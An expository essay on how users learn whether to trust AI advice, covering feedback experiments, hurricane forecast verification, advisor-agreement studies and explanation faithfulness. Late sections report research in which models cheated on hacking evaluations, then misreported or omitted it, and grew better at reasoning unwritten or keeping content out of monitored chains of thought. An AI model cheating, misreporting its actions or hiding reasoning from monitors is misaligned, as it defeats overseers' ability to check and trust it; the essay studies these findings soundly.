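Even accurate feedback often leaves people's stated expectations unchanged. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be correct in future. Of the 7,200 ratings, 67.3% were identical to the previous one.

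How much should they have changed? The researchers compared the ratings with a Bayesian benchmark, which treats a person's starting expectation as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations:

$$p = \frac{S p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

Here *p<sub>0</sub>* is the starting expectation, *S* is the number of observations it counts as, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers seen since. If someone starts at 70% with *S* = 10 (the value the researchers used when they couldn't estimate a person's own), one wrong answer should lower the expectation to 7/11, or about 64%, and one right answer should raise it to 8/11, or about 73%.

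On average, ratings moved about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494). Among ratings that moved, the slope was 0.949. The apparent caution therefore comes partly from combining many ratings that didn't move with a smaller number that moved about as far as the benchmark. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people update almost perfectly once they decide to update, because selecting only the ratings that moved affects the result.

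They also warn that an unchanged rating doesn't prove an unchanged belief. In the example above, the benchmark change after a right answer was less than three points, so a person who thinks in round numbers may reasonably leave the rating alone. Larger surprises were more likely to change the rating.

Rounding is a less convincing explanation for the people whose ratings never moved in all 30 trials. Their feedback was about as surprising as everyone else's. Their ratings were off from the AI's actual accuracy on a task by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of the task. Among people who changed their rating at least once, the average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1, which is still large after ten known outcomes.

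These results are compatible with the rapid learning that Li and Steyvers found, because the two experiments measured different things. Li and Steyvers inferred people's expectations from 50 yes-or-no judgements, each with a cent at stake, in a task with one very strong cue. Biswas and colleagues asked for an overall expectation as a percentage, and someone might become more careful about some answers without changing that number. But in both experiments, some people saw plenty of corrective feedback and showed little sign of using it, so experience does not necessarily make a user's trust well calibrated.

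### Hurricane forecasters and an opaque model

Weather forecasting is one of the few professions that come close to meeting these conditions outside the laboratory. According to Learning Spy's education blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), Hogarth used meteorologists as an example of people well placed to develop accurate intuitions.

In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center began using an AI model from Google DeepMind. Conventional models solve equations that describe the physics of the atmosphere, but the AI model relies on patterns in records of past storms. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, told Michigan Public (2025) that a person could not extract those patterns unaided. Forecasters don't know why the model succeeds or fails on a given storm. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy said that this "makes us a little uncomfortable" (Meszaros, 2026, *How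 AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Nobody can check a forecast when the model produces it, but the storm's actual path is known within five days.

The center keeps score systematically. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe the procedure. Every six hours, forecasters predict a storm's position and wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the center measures the distance between each predicted position and where the storm actually was. It then compares the average error with that of a simple baseline, which knows only the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms have moved:

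$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_{\text{baseline}} - e_{\text{forecast}}}{e_{\text{baseline}}}$$

In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour forecast missed by an average of 53.4 nautical miles and had a skill of 72%, which implies that the baseline missed by about 190. Comparing against the baseline helps keep an easy season from making every forecaster look good. The center also compares models only on identical sets of forecasts, so no model scores better just because it made no forecast in difficult cases.

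By September 2026, the record covered two seasons. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives the scores up to 6 September, using data from Franklin. The table combines them with the center's results for 2025.

| Season and region | DeepMind's model on a storm's path | DeepMind's model on a storm's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | Slightly better than the official forecast up to 72 hours ahead | Worse than the official forecast at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about equal |
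| 2025, eastern Pacific | Better than the official forecast from 48 to 120 hours ahead | Best individual model up to 48 hours, but behind specialised hurricane models after that |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | Up to 30% better than the official forecast at five days | About equal to the official forecast |

Forecasters can therefore trust the same model to different degrees for different purposes. Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, is an example. Meszaros reports that the model forecast a track toward the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models initially forecast one toward Louisiana. The center's forecast, which blends several models, was better than the model's at predicting the storm's strength.

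The scores also exposed a serious fault in another AI model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In 2025, it predicted storms' paths about as well as DeepMind's model did, but Lowry describes its forecasts of their strength as "absolutely atrocious", worse than assuming typical behaviour for such storms. It consistently underestimated their strength. People can compensate for a consistent error once they know about it, much as Li and Steyvers's participants did with an overconfident AI. In August 2026, the developers introduced a correction that cut the error to about a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season. The correction didn't yet cover the sets of forecasts that professionals prefer, so Lowry advised remaining cautious about those.

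None of this shows that forecasters can tell when a particular DeepMind forecast is about to fail, and the official results give some reason to doubt it. The center's forecasters use the model alongside others, yet in 2026 they predicted storms' paths less accurately than it did. If they could reliably spot its bad predictions and replace them with better ones, their own forecasts should have been more accurate than the model's.

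Under-reliance may explain part of that gap, and a deliberate policy may explain some of it too. Lowry says the center gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts initially changed far more from one to the next than the official ones did, although DeepMind's errors were substantially lower overall.

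The record also contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered only 13 storms, and the comparison with DeepMind's model leaves out the first two. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so the evidence is closer to 11 observations than to 240. That may be enough to show a large average advantage, but a rare type of failure could easily go undetected.

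Lowry told Meszaros that AI developers can update a model within weeks or months, whereas conventional models change once a year at best. DeepMind was already showing forecasts from an experimental newer system in September 2026. Developers can test a new version on past storms excluded from its training data, but forecasters can see how it performs on only about 14 new storms in an average Atlantic season.

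## What people learn about an AI when no outcome is reported

Hurricane forecasters learn within days where a storm went, but someone who asks an AI whether a contract clause is enforceable, or why an empire fell, may never learn whether the answer was right. They can still form an opinion of the AI, because they often have their own view to compare with its answer. The AI seems reliable when the two match, and less reliable when its answer conflicts with something they are sure of.

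People can judge an advisor by how often the advisor agrees with them, giving more weight to questions on which they feel sure of their own answer. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) calls this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. Suppose someone is 80% sure of their answer to a yes-or-no question and the advisor disagrees. If that confidence is accurate, there is still a 20% chance that the advisor is right, so the disagreement is evidence against the advisor, but not conclusive evidence. If the person were only 50% sure, they would learn nothing about the advisor from the disagreement.

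### How much agreement can reveal

Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that the user is right with probability *a* and the advisor with probability *b*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If the user is right 70% of the time and the advisor 90%, they agree on 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% of questions. If the advisor is right 60% of the time, they agree on 54%. Agreement rises with the advisor's accuracy, so a user can in principle tell a better advisor from a worse one without seeing the correct answers.

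But a user who treated the agreement rate as the advisor's accuracy would rate the 90% advisor at 66%. Even a perfect advisor would agree with this user only 70% of the time, because the user is right only 70% of the time. Users who just count agreements can therefore never learn that an advisor is more accurate than they are.

Agreement is also a weak signal. With feedback, the user would see a 30-point difference between the two advisors. About 15 answers from each would make that difference twice its standard error, a common rough test for telling a real difference from chance. From agreement alone, the user would see a 12-point difference and need about 130 answers from each to meet the same test.

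Users' confidence in their own answers can help them tell a better advisor from a worse one. Suppose the user is 90% accurate on half of the questions and guesses on the other half, so their overall accuracy is still 70%. On the confident half, they agree with the better advisor 82% of the time and with the worse one 58% of the time. On the guesses, they agree with each advisor half the time. Ignoring the guesses therefore doubles the difference in agreement to 24 points, and about 27 confident questions with each advisor would be enough.

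A user who guesses at every answer can't learn how accurate an AI is from how often they agree with it. When *a* is 0.5, the formula gives 50% agreement whatever the value of *b*, so a good advisor and a bad one look the same. Many people who consult an AI are close to this position because they ask about things they don't know.

The formula also assumes that the user's errors and the AI's errors are independent. If the two make all the same errors, they agree 100% of the time even if both are right only 70% of the time, and the AI's record looks perfect to the user. Language models probably share some errors with their users, because they learn from human writing and may pick up common misconceptions from it. Training a model to win human approval could add to these shared errors by rewarding answers that match what users already think. A model with different errors would look worse to the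 user but be more useful, because it could correct some of the user's mistakes.

### Experiments with simulated advisors

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the heuristic in three experiments. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, chose the box with more dots and stated how confident they were. They then heard the opinion of a simulated advisor, represented by a photograph and a recorded voice, and gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep each person right about 70% of the time. About half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others received no feedback on individual answers. The researchers asked participants how much they trusted each advisor and measured how far each advisor's opinion moved their answers.

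In the first experiment, the advisors' errors were independent of the participants'. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time, and each gave advice about 100 times. By the formula above, a person who is right 70% of the time would agree with the more accurate advisors on 62% of trials and with the less accurate ones on 54%. People without feedback still gave more weight to the more accurate advisors. They also gave more weight to advisors who sounded sure only when they were right, even though all four sounded sure equally often.

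Overall, the researchers found no reliable difference between people with feedback and people without it. Each group had only 23 people, so the study could have missed a real difference. Among people without feedback, the advisors' accuracy had a statistically significant effect on how far participants moved their answers, but not on the trust they reported.

The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, while another was right 60% of the time and agreed 80% of the time. Without feedback, people's stated trust rose with agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Accuracy still affected how far they moved their answers, but less than agreement did. With feedback, people's stated trust depended mainly on accuracy, though they still trusted an advisor who often agreed with them somewhat more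 than an equally accurate one who agreed less often.

The researchers designed the agreeable but inaccurate advisor to agree slightly more often when the participant was wrong (83% of the time) than when the participant was right (79%). Its agreement was therefore weak evidence that the participant was wrong, and would have made an ideal observer slightly less confident.

In the third experiment, all the advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant 58% of the time. When participants were right, one advisor agreed more often if they were confident, another agreed more often if they were unsure, and a third agreed equally often either way. Without feedback, participants trusted the first advisor most, although its lead over the second was not statistically significant. With feedback, they trusted the first least and preferred the second. The second was also the most useful,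 since people gain little from hearing that they are right when they are already sure.

Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated groups of people who took advice from one another. Two groups were equally accurate but began with opposite biases. When feedback was rare, the simulated people came to trust those who shared their bias. If they also chose whom to ask based on trust, the biases lasted and sometimes became extreme, whereas constant feedback removed them. Similarly, a person who tries several AI systems and keeps the one that seems most sensible could end up with the one that shares their mistakes.

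### Agreement with a machine-learning model

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether people judge a machine in the same way. In the study, 301 people read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. They received no feedback.

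The first 20 questions were ones on which people in an earlier study had felt sure of their predictions. Most people had been right on 14 of them and wrong on six. Each participant saw predictions from one of three models, each of which was right on 14 of the 20.

| Agreement with most people's predictions | Right where most people were right | Right where most people were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
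| 70% | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 |
| 40% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 6 |

The three models then made identical predictions on ten questions that people tended to be unsure about. Participants who had used the model with 100% agreement followed these predictions more often than those who had used the model with 40% agreement, including when the predictions were wrong. The effect was small to moderate. The 100% agreement group also rated their model as more accurate, more reliable and easier to understand, though they had seen only its predictions.

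The model people trusted most made the same error on all six questions that most people got wrong, so it could not have corrected any of those errors. The model they trusted least answered all six correctly, but it was wrong on six other questions that most people got right. To benefit from it, people would have needed to know when to ignore it.

In another experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people the model's accuracy on the first 20 questions, which was either 50% or 80%. People then relied more on the more accurate model, and whether the model had agreed with them no longer had a detectable effect of its own on their reliance. When accuracy was 80%, participants still described a model that had agreed with them as more competent and reliable, but they did not follow it more. An organisation that deploys an AI could therefore help its users by testing it on questions with known answers and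 publishing the result, if those questions resemble the ones users ask.

A third experiment suggests that people do more than count agreements. Lu and Yin varied how sure participants felt of their own predictions when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed with it. Disagreeing on questions where they felt sure made participants rely on the model less, but only if they had also felt sure on most of the questions where they agreed. This may be because people compare the model with themselves. Participants who had felt unsure when they agreed with the model tended to rate its accuracy lower, but they also tended to rate their own accuracy lower, so they had less reason to prefer their own judgement.

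### Conversations with an advisor that is always wrong

A chatbot can also argue for its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people learn how reliable such an advisor is. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

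In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's now-retired GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to use false information. During the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers counted participants as persuaded if they gave the advisor's answer after the conversation. The table shows how often this happened in the fifth.

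| Experiment and advisor | Feedback after each conversation | Advisor previously always right | Previously right half the time | Previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

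Experiment 1 ended with a question that participants had been especially unsure about. Participants given feedback became more sceptical of an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row, but 61% of them still adopted its answer. Across all three groups, average confidence on this question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, but accuracy did not improve (51% before and 47% after).

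Experiment 2 was the same except that participants never saw the correct answers. Without them, an advisor that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of people, almost exactly as many as one that had always been right.

Experiment 3 provides stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The test was also harder, because the final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the advisor that had been right persuaded 67% of people and the one that had been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The worse advisor's apparent advantage was not statistically significant, so the result is best read as no sign of learning.

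Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a message that named the supposedly correct answer. With feedback, these messages persuaded 25% of people if earlier messages had been right and 6% if earlier messages had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People thus learned from known outcomes whether or not the advisor gave reasons. Across all groups in the experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of people, compared with 17% for messages alone.

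### Trust that starts high

For Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and had them talk to either GPT-5 or another participant. GPT-5 and the human advisors had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. Among people who disagreed with their advisor in the first conversation, when they had no record by which to judge the advisor, the AI persuaded 83% and the human advisors persuaded 50%.

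A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisors. An AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap between the AI and the humans may partly reflect how well each could argue, since people may give little credit to an advisor who has been right four times but can't explain why. The human advisors were ordinary participants who often knew little about the subject, and their typical message was about a quarter as long as the AI's.

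In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people relied heavily on the AI from the start, and their reliance fell mainly when feedback exposed errors. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to gain trust as the advisor proved itself. In Experiment 4, the always-right AI's success rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which was not a significant increase. The 83% may overstate the starting point, because most of the first conversations involved true claims, which are easier to defend. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added later, showed a rise from 74% to 90%. So people may gain some trust from a good record, but they don't seem to need one before they follow an AI's advice.

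If trust starts high and falls only when people discover errors, then people who get no feedback will keep trusting a bad advisor. Someone who used one for a year without discovering any of its errors could honestly say that it had never let them down.

### Noticing errors without losing trust

Participants showed some resistance to arguments for false answers. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, among people who disagreed with the AI and received no feedback, it persuaded 81% when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. Yet this resistance didn't make people more sceptical in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

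Across all four experiments, people resisted false claims better when they were more confident in their original answer. The researchers compared how often the AI persuaded people of true and false answers, using only conversations in which the AI's record could not explain the difference. The AI persuaded people who were 50% confident of false answers almost as often as true ones. It persuaded those who were 90% confident of true answers about 17 percentage points more often than false ones. People can therefore detect some bad answers on subjects they know well, but they are much less able to do so on the questions where they most need help.

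People's ratings of the advisor sometimes reflected its accuracy better than their behaviour did. In Experiment 2, participants said the always-right advisor had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, though they followed both equally often. In Experiment 1, those who had seen the always-wrong advisor fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still accepted its next answer.

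Participants also didn't recognise that someone had told the AI to mislead them. When asked about the advisor's false statements, they rated honest error and deliberate deception similarly as explanations. Their self-rated expertise in a subject didn't predict how well they resisted persuasion, but people who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

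Pescetelli and Yeung's participants learned something about their advisors without feedback, while participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments apparently did not. This is probably mainly because Jones and colleagues deliberately removed the cue the heuristic depends on.

In the first four conversations, participants felt sure of their original answers, but only two of the four were right. An advisor that was always right agreed with the two right answers and disagreed with the two wrong ones. An advisor that was always wrong did the reverse. Both therefore agreed twice and disagreed twice. In the formula, this is the case where *a* is 0.5 and people learn nothing about an advisor from whether it agrees with them.

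Confidence would have been a poor guide even without this balancing, because the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong. When participants were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time, so they would have agreed with a perfect advisor on 55% of those answers and with one that was always wrong on 45%. Nobody could reliably detect that difference in four conversations, whereas Pescetelli and Yeung's participants heard from each advisor about 100 times in the first experiment.

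The form of the advice may also have mattered. Pescetelli and Yeung's advisors only named a side, with varying confidence. The AI could explain away an implausible answer, invent supporting facts or flatter the participant, and early flattery was associated with successful persuasion. Two-choice questions also hide some clues to bad advice, because a wrong answer may look no stranger than a right one. In an earlier experiment that Jones and colleagues discuss, people instead estimated the dates of historical events, so an advisor who put the US constitution in 1450 would have been obviously wrong.

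Jones and colleagues' result therefore leaves open the possibility that people can sometimes learn about an AI without feedback. An experienced accountant who asks an AI about bookkeeping will usually be right when they feel sure, and will often see a bad system disagree with them. The result applies better to people asking about subjects where their confidence is a poor guide or where they have no opinion.

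The first three experiments also tested only undergraduates at one American university. Participants had five short conversations in a single session, with no reward for correct answers, so the experiments cannot show what people learn over months of use or when an error would cost them money. The advisors may have been unusually convincing because they were trying to persuade people of false answers, unlike ordinary assistants that make mistakes. However, Jones and colleagues point out that people and AI systems might argue even more persuasively for errors they make by accident.

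### Developers who misjudged how much AI helped them

People can also misjudge an AI when they see many results but lack the comparison they need. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They asked 16 programmers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI tools, and the programmer recorded how long the task took.

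Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Several months of experience had barely changed the programmers' opinion that AI saved them time. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

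This trial measured beliefs about the AI's usefulness, not about the correctness of its answers. The programmers could usually tell whether their code worked, and other developers reviewed most of it. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. They completed an average of about 15 tasks each, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks took from minutes to hours. With so few tasks of such different lengths, a 20% increase or decrease in completion time would be hard to notice. Most people who use AI at work have even less evidence, because nobody assigns some of their tasks to be done without it.

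The slowdown may no longer exist. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR believes AI was probably saving programmers time by early 2026, and probably more than these figures suggest.

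METR also considers the new data unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

The 2025 trial therefore remains useful evidence about people's judgement, but not about what current tools can do. METR still warns that programmers' estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable. If the tools now save time, the programmers' original belief may have become true without their judgement improving. Those who refuse to work without AI also lose the chance to find out by comparing their speed with and without it.

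## What questioning an AI reveals about its correctness

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments could question their AI advisor for five minutes at a time, yet without feedback they trusted a bad advisor about as much as a good one. Nobody had told them what to ask. In their Warwick Business School article, Chater and Myers recommend more specific questions, about a changed assumption, a reason, a related answer or an earlier statement. Each question is a probe, a follow-up test that an answer can pass or fail. An answer passes if the system's response satisfies the user, for example because the reasons seem sound or the related answers fit together.

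### When passing a probe is evidence

A right answer will usually pass a reasonable probe. How much the user learns from a pass depends on how often wrong answers pass as well. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right before the probe, *h* the share of right answers that pass and *f* the share of wrong answers that pass. Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

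Suppose a user starts out 70% sure that an AI's answer is right, and right answers pass questioning 95% of the time. Out of 100 such answers, 70 are right, and 66.5 of those pass on average. If wrong answers pass 90% of the time, 27 of the 30 wrong ones also pass. The user should then be 66.5/93.5, or about 71%, sure of an answer that passes, barely more than before. If wrong answers pass only 30% of the time, nine of them pass, and the user should be about 88% sure.

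| Wrong answers that pass | Probability of being right after a pass | Probability of being right after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 71% | 54% |
| 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 30% | 88% | 14% |
| 5% | 98% | 11% |

A failure can therefore be informative even when a pass is not. With the 90% probe, a pass adds one point, while a failure subtracts 16.

The user can't see which row of the table applies. About 94 of the 100 answers pass the 90% probe, and about 76 pass the 30% probe. The 90% probe is less useful but makes the system look more reliable, so someone who judges an AI by how well it stands up to questioning may be most impressed when the questions were least informative.

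Asking more questions helps less than it seems to. An answer would have to pass the 90% probe about 21 times to raise the user's confidence as much as passing the 30% probe once, even if the passes were independent. They rarely are, because whatever lets a wrong answer pass one probe tends to let it pass the next.

### Consistency across answers

The value of a consistency check depends on why the answer is wrong. A language model that hasn't learned a fact may guess, and its guess may change the next time it is asked. A study published in *Nature* in 2024 used this variation to find errors. A second AI compared several answers from the first and used their consistency to estimate how uncertain the first one was. Scientific American reported that Jannik Kossen, one of the researchers, compared this to realising that a certain person is prone to "inconsistent stories". The method was better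 than earlier ones at spotting fabricated answers.

A model that has learned something false will repeat it every time. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and that half of the errors are guesses among four equally likely options and half are learned misconceptions. The user asks each question twice more, in new conversations, and counts an answer as passing if all three match. Only one guess in 16 passes, but every misconception does, so 53% of wrong answers pass. If 95% of right answers pass, the user's confidence in an answer that passes rises from 70% to 81%. More repetition would remove only the few remaining guesses, so it could not raise that figure above about 82%.

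Asking the question again in a new conversation matters because, within a single conversation, the earlier answer is in the model's context and the model may repeat it, which makes a guess look like knowledge.

Asking an AI a related question can test more than repeating the original one. Someone who has asked when a treaty was signed could separately ask how old one of the signatories was at the time. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is false, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Answers that agree could still both be wrong, for example if they came from the same mistaken history book.

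Developers may also make models more consistent on purpose. *Position* (2026) argues that it is time to optimise language models for self-consistency. Correcting the false answer in each contradictory pair makes a model more accurate. But if training only makes the answers match, some pairs will agree on a false answer, and users will no longer see a contradiction that could warn them.

### Changing an assumption

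Someone who asks an AI how much tax they owe on the sale of a house can ask again with a lower sale price. If the tax goes up, at least one of the answers is probably wrong. But the user has to know whether the tax should rise or fall, and the test would miss many errors. A system that applied last year's tax rates would pass, because the tax under those rates also falls with the price.

Chater and Myers suggest asking, "What would you say if this assumption changed?" The system then has to predict its own behaviour, which is different from changing the assumption and seeing what happens. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models could name a change to the input that would change their answer. Models could easily name a large change that worked, but this reveals little about what the answer depended on. They were unreliable at finding the smallest change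 that would work. They didn't try to predict their own response unprompted, and telling them to do so brought no significant improvement.

Newer results are better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were much more likely to propose edits that did change their own predictions (a correlation of 0.87), and that the edits stayed close to the original text. Even so, users don't need to rely on the model's forecast, because they can test its behaviour directly by asking the altered question in a new conversation.

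### Asking for reasons

A user can treat an AI's stated reason as an argument for its answer or as a report of how it reached that answer. If the user can check every step of an argument, as with a proof, it doesn't matter whether the argument describes what happened inside the model. A user who can't assess the argument may still hope to learn something from the reason as a report, and then it matters whether the report is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

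A model's explanation of its answer is not guaranteed to reflect how it reached that answer. When a model explains an answer it has already given, it runs a further computation that takes the answer as part of its input. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this computation might not use whatever drove the decision, and could instead build a plausible story from the answer alone. Reading more transcripts can't show which happened. If researchers change something that they know alters the answer, and the explanation doesn't mention it, the model may have ignored that factor when writing the explanation or may have used it without naming it. Telling these apart requires looking inside the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for reasons may also influence the decision the user is trying to examine.

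Explanations do carry some information about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease. Their test had four steps:

1. The model being tested judges a case and explains its judgement.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the case, the judgement and a similar case that differs in one or two details, such as the patient's age.
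3. The predictor guesses what the first model will say about the similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
4. The first model judges the similar case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered, where *A* is the predictor's accuracy:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

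An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% scores 30%, because it gains 6 of the 20 points available. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Models also explained themselves better than other models could explain them, even when the other model was stronger and had given the same answer. This suggests that explanations draw on some self-knowledge, not only on what anyone could infer from the answer.

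But some explanations misled all five predictors. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and about 6% to 9% for the larger ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. A user who read only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that the principle was the model's real reason.

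Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's behavior, but a predictable model can still be wrong. If a model gives age too much weight in diagnosing heart disease, its explanation might correctly cite the patient's age as the deciding factor. A cardiologist could spot the mistake, but the patient would learn what the answer depended on without knowing whether to believe it. The observers in the study were also AI models, so people might find the same explanations more or less useful.

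### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, known as a chain of thought. This reasoning can shape the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring it for misbehaviour as potentially far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports an experiment that used a monitor, another AI that judges the model's behaviour. The monitor's judgements improved when researchers asked models follow-up questions and gave it the reasoning the models wrote in response. A person who sees only the final reply to a follow-up question would have less evidence to judge by.

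The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had more discouraging results when it asked models directly about their conduct. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests with explicit rules, in which models had to find a hidden string of characters. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or by attacking a system outside the test. When researchers asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge this, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

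AISI acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood the rules. Its researchers could compare each model's account with a full record of its actions, while someone who asks a chatbot whether it cut corners has only its reply.

AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), suggests that written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide. It tracked the properties that let overseers catch a model doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models in the tests could solve this way would take the same student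 about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning may leave most of what determined its answer out of the reasoning it does write.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when the researchers told them to. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to follow such instructions, for example to avoid certain keywords. Even the newer models had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, and the tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

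OpenAI researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Their paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text, the basic skill that language models learn first, can also solve harder problems without written reasoning. Later stages of training can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect.

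Most of this work is about catching misconduct, but users more often face honest mistakes. In both cases, reasoning that omits what produced an answer can't reveal what was wrong with it.

### How people read an explanation

Even a faithful explanation helps only if readers respond to it differently when the answer is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were barely better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. To find out what the participants were responding to, they ran a second experiment in which the models explained each answer in different styles. The explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence, and were long, short or just a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

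Longer explanations made participants more likely to believe both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. Their AUC, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence, where 0.5 is guessing. The evidence favoured no real difference between the two. A user who feels reassured after asking for more detail may be responding to the amount of text.

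The stated confidence also strongly affected participants. The researchers simulated answers that included "I am not sure" only when a model's internal confidence was low and "I am sure" only when it was high. Participants' expectations then came closer to the models' real accuracy, and they could better tell which answers were likely to be right.

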